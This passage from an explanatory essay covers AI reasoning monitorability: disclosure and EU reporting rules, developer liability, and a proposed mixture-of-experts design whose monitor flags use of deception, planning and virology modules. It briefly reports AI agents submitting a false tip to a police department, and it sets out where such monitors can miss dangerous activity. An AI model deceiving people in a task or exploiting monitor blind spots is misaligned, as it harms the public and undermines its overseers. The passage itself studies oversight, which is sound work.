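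Disclosure would show B whether A had kept its promise, but wouldn't by itself remove A's 3 units of profit. Davies and Bearman acknowledge this limit in Astra's case. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability, faced considerable public scrutiny and released the model anyway.

In Europe, disclosure may be more than voluntary. The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the code turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A filing would inform the regulator of the decline, but it would not require developers to keep reasoning readable.

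### Making developers answer for the loss

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki goes further than reporting rules and calls for widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet to continue development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Under a binding standard, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable would no longer have to worry that a competitor will gain by not doing so.

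In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They begin with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

Holding developers responsible for such harm would change their incentives. If A dropped readable reasoning while B kept it, and A had to pay for the 6 units of harm this causes the public, A would lose 5 instead of gaining 1. But a court or regulator would first have to establish what the system did and why. A model with unreadable reasoning leaves less evidence, so its developer might be harder to hold responsible than the developer of a readable one.

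### Building a replacement

People inside OpenAI disagree about how much effort readable reasoning deserves. Joshua Achiam, who works there, argued that any long-term safety strategy that depends on readable reasoning will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before anyone has a replacement. Whether keeping reasoning readable is worth the effort now therefore depends partly on how soon another method could replace it.

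*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a network that would reveal which abilities it was using even if it wrote nothing. It builds on mixture-of-experts models, the kind used in *SMELT*. A general "commander" would process the text first and pass it to one or more modules. One module would handle ordinary work, while others would hold dangerous knowledge, such as virology or hacking. Shared layers would then turn the result into output.

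To keep the abilities separate, developers would label the training data by subject. Training on virology, for example, would change the virology module and change the others little or not at all. The commander would also have specialised parts for skills such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would track which parts the model used for each token. Using the virology module might be harmless on its own, but if the model also made heavy use of the deception and planning parts, the monitor could issue a warning or switch off the virology module.

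Watts and Sokol expect this to cost less than having another language model read every chain of thought, which they say can add 20% to the cost of running a model. They also expect any loss of capability to be tolerable, since mixture-of-experts models already work well. But they present no results for the design, which is only a proposal. Dangerous knowledge could leak into the general module, where the monitor would miss it. The signals could also be ambiguous, because a model might use its deception experts to judge whether a web page is truthful.

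Even if the design worked, it would replace only part of what a readable chain of thought provides. The monitor could detect that a model was using its knowledge of viruses while planning several steps ahead, but not whether the plan was to make a vaccine or a weapon.
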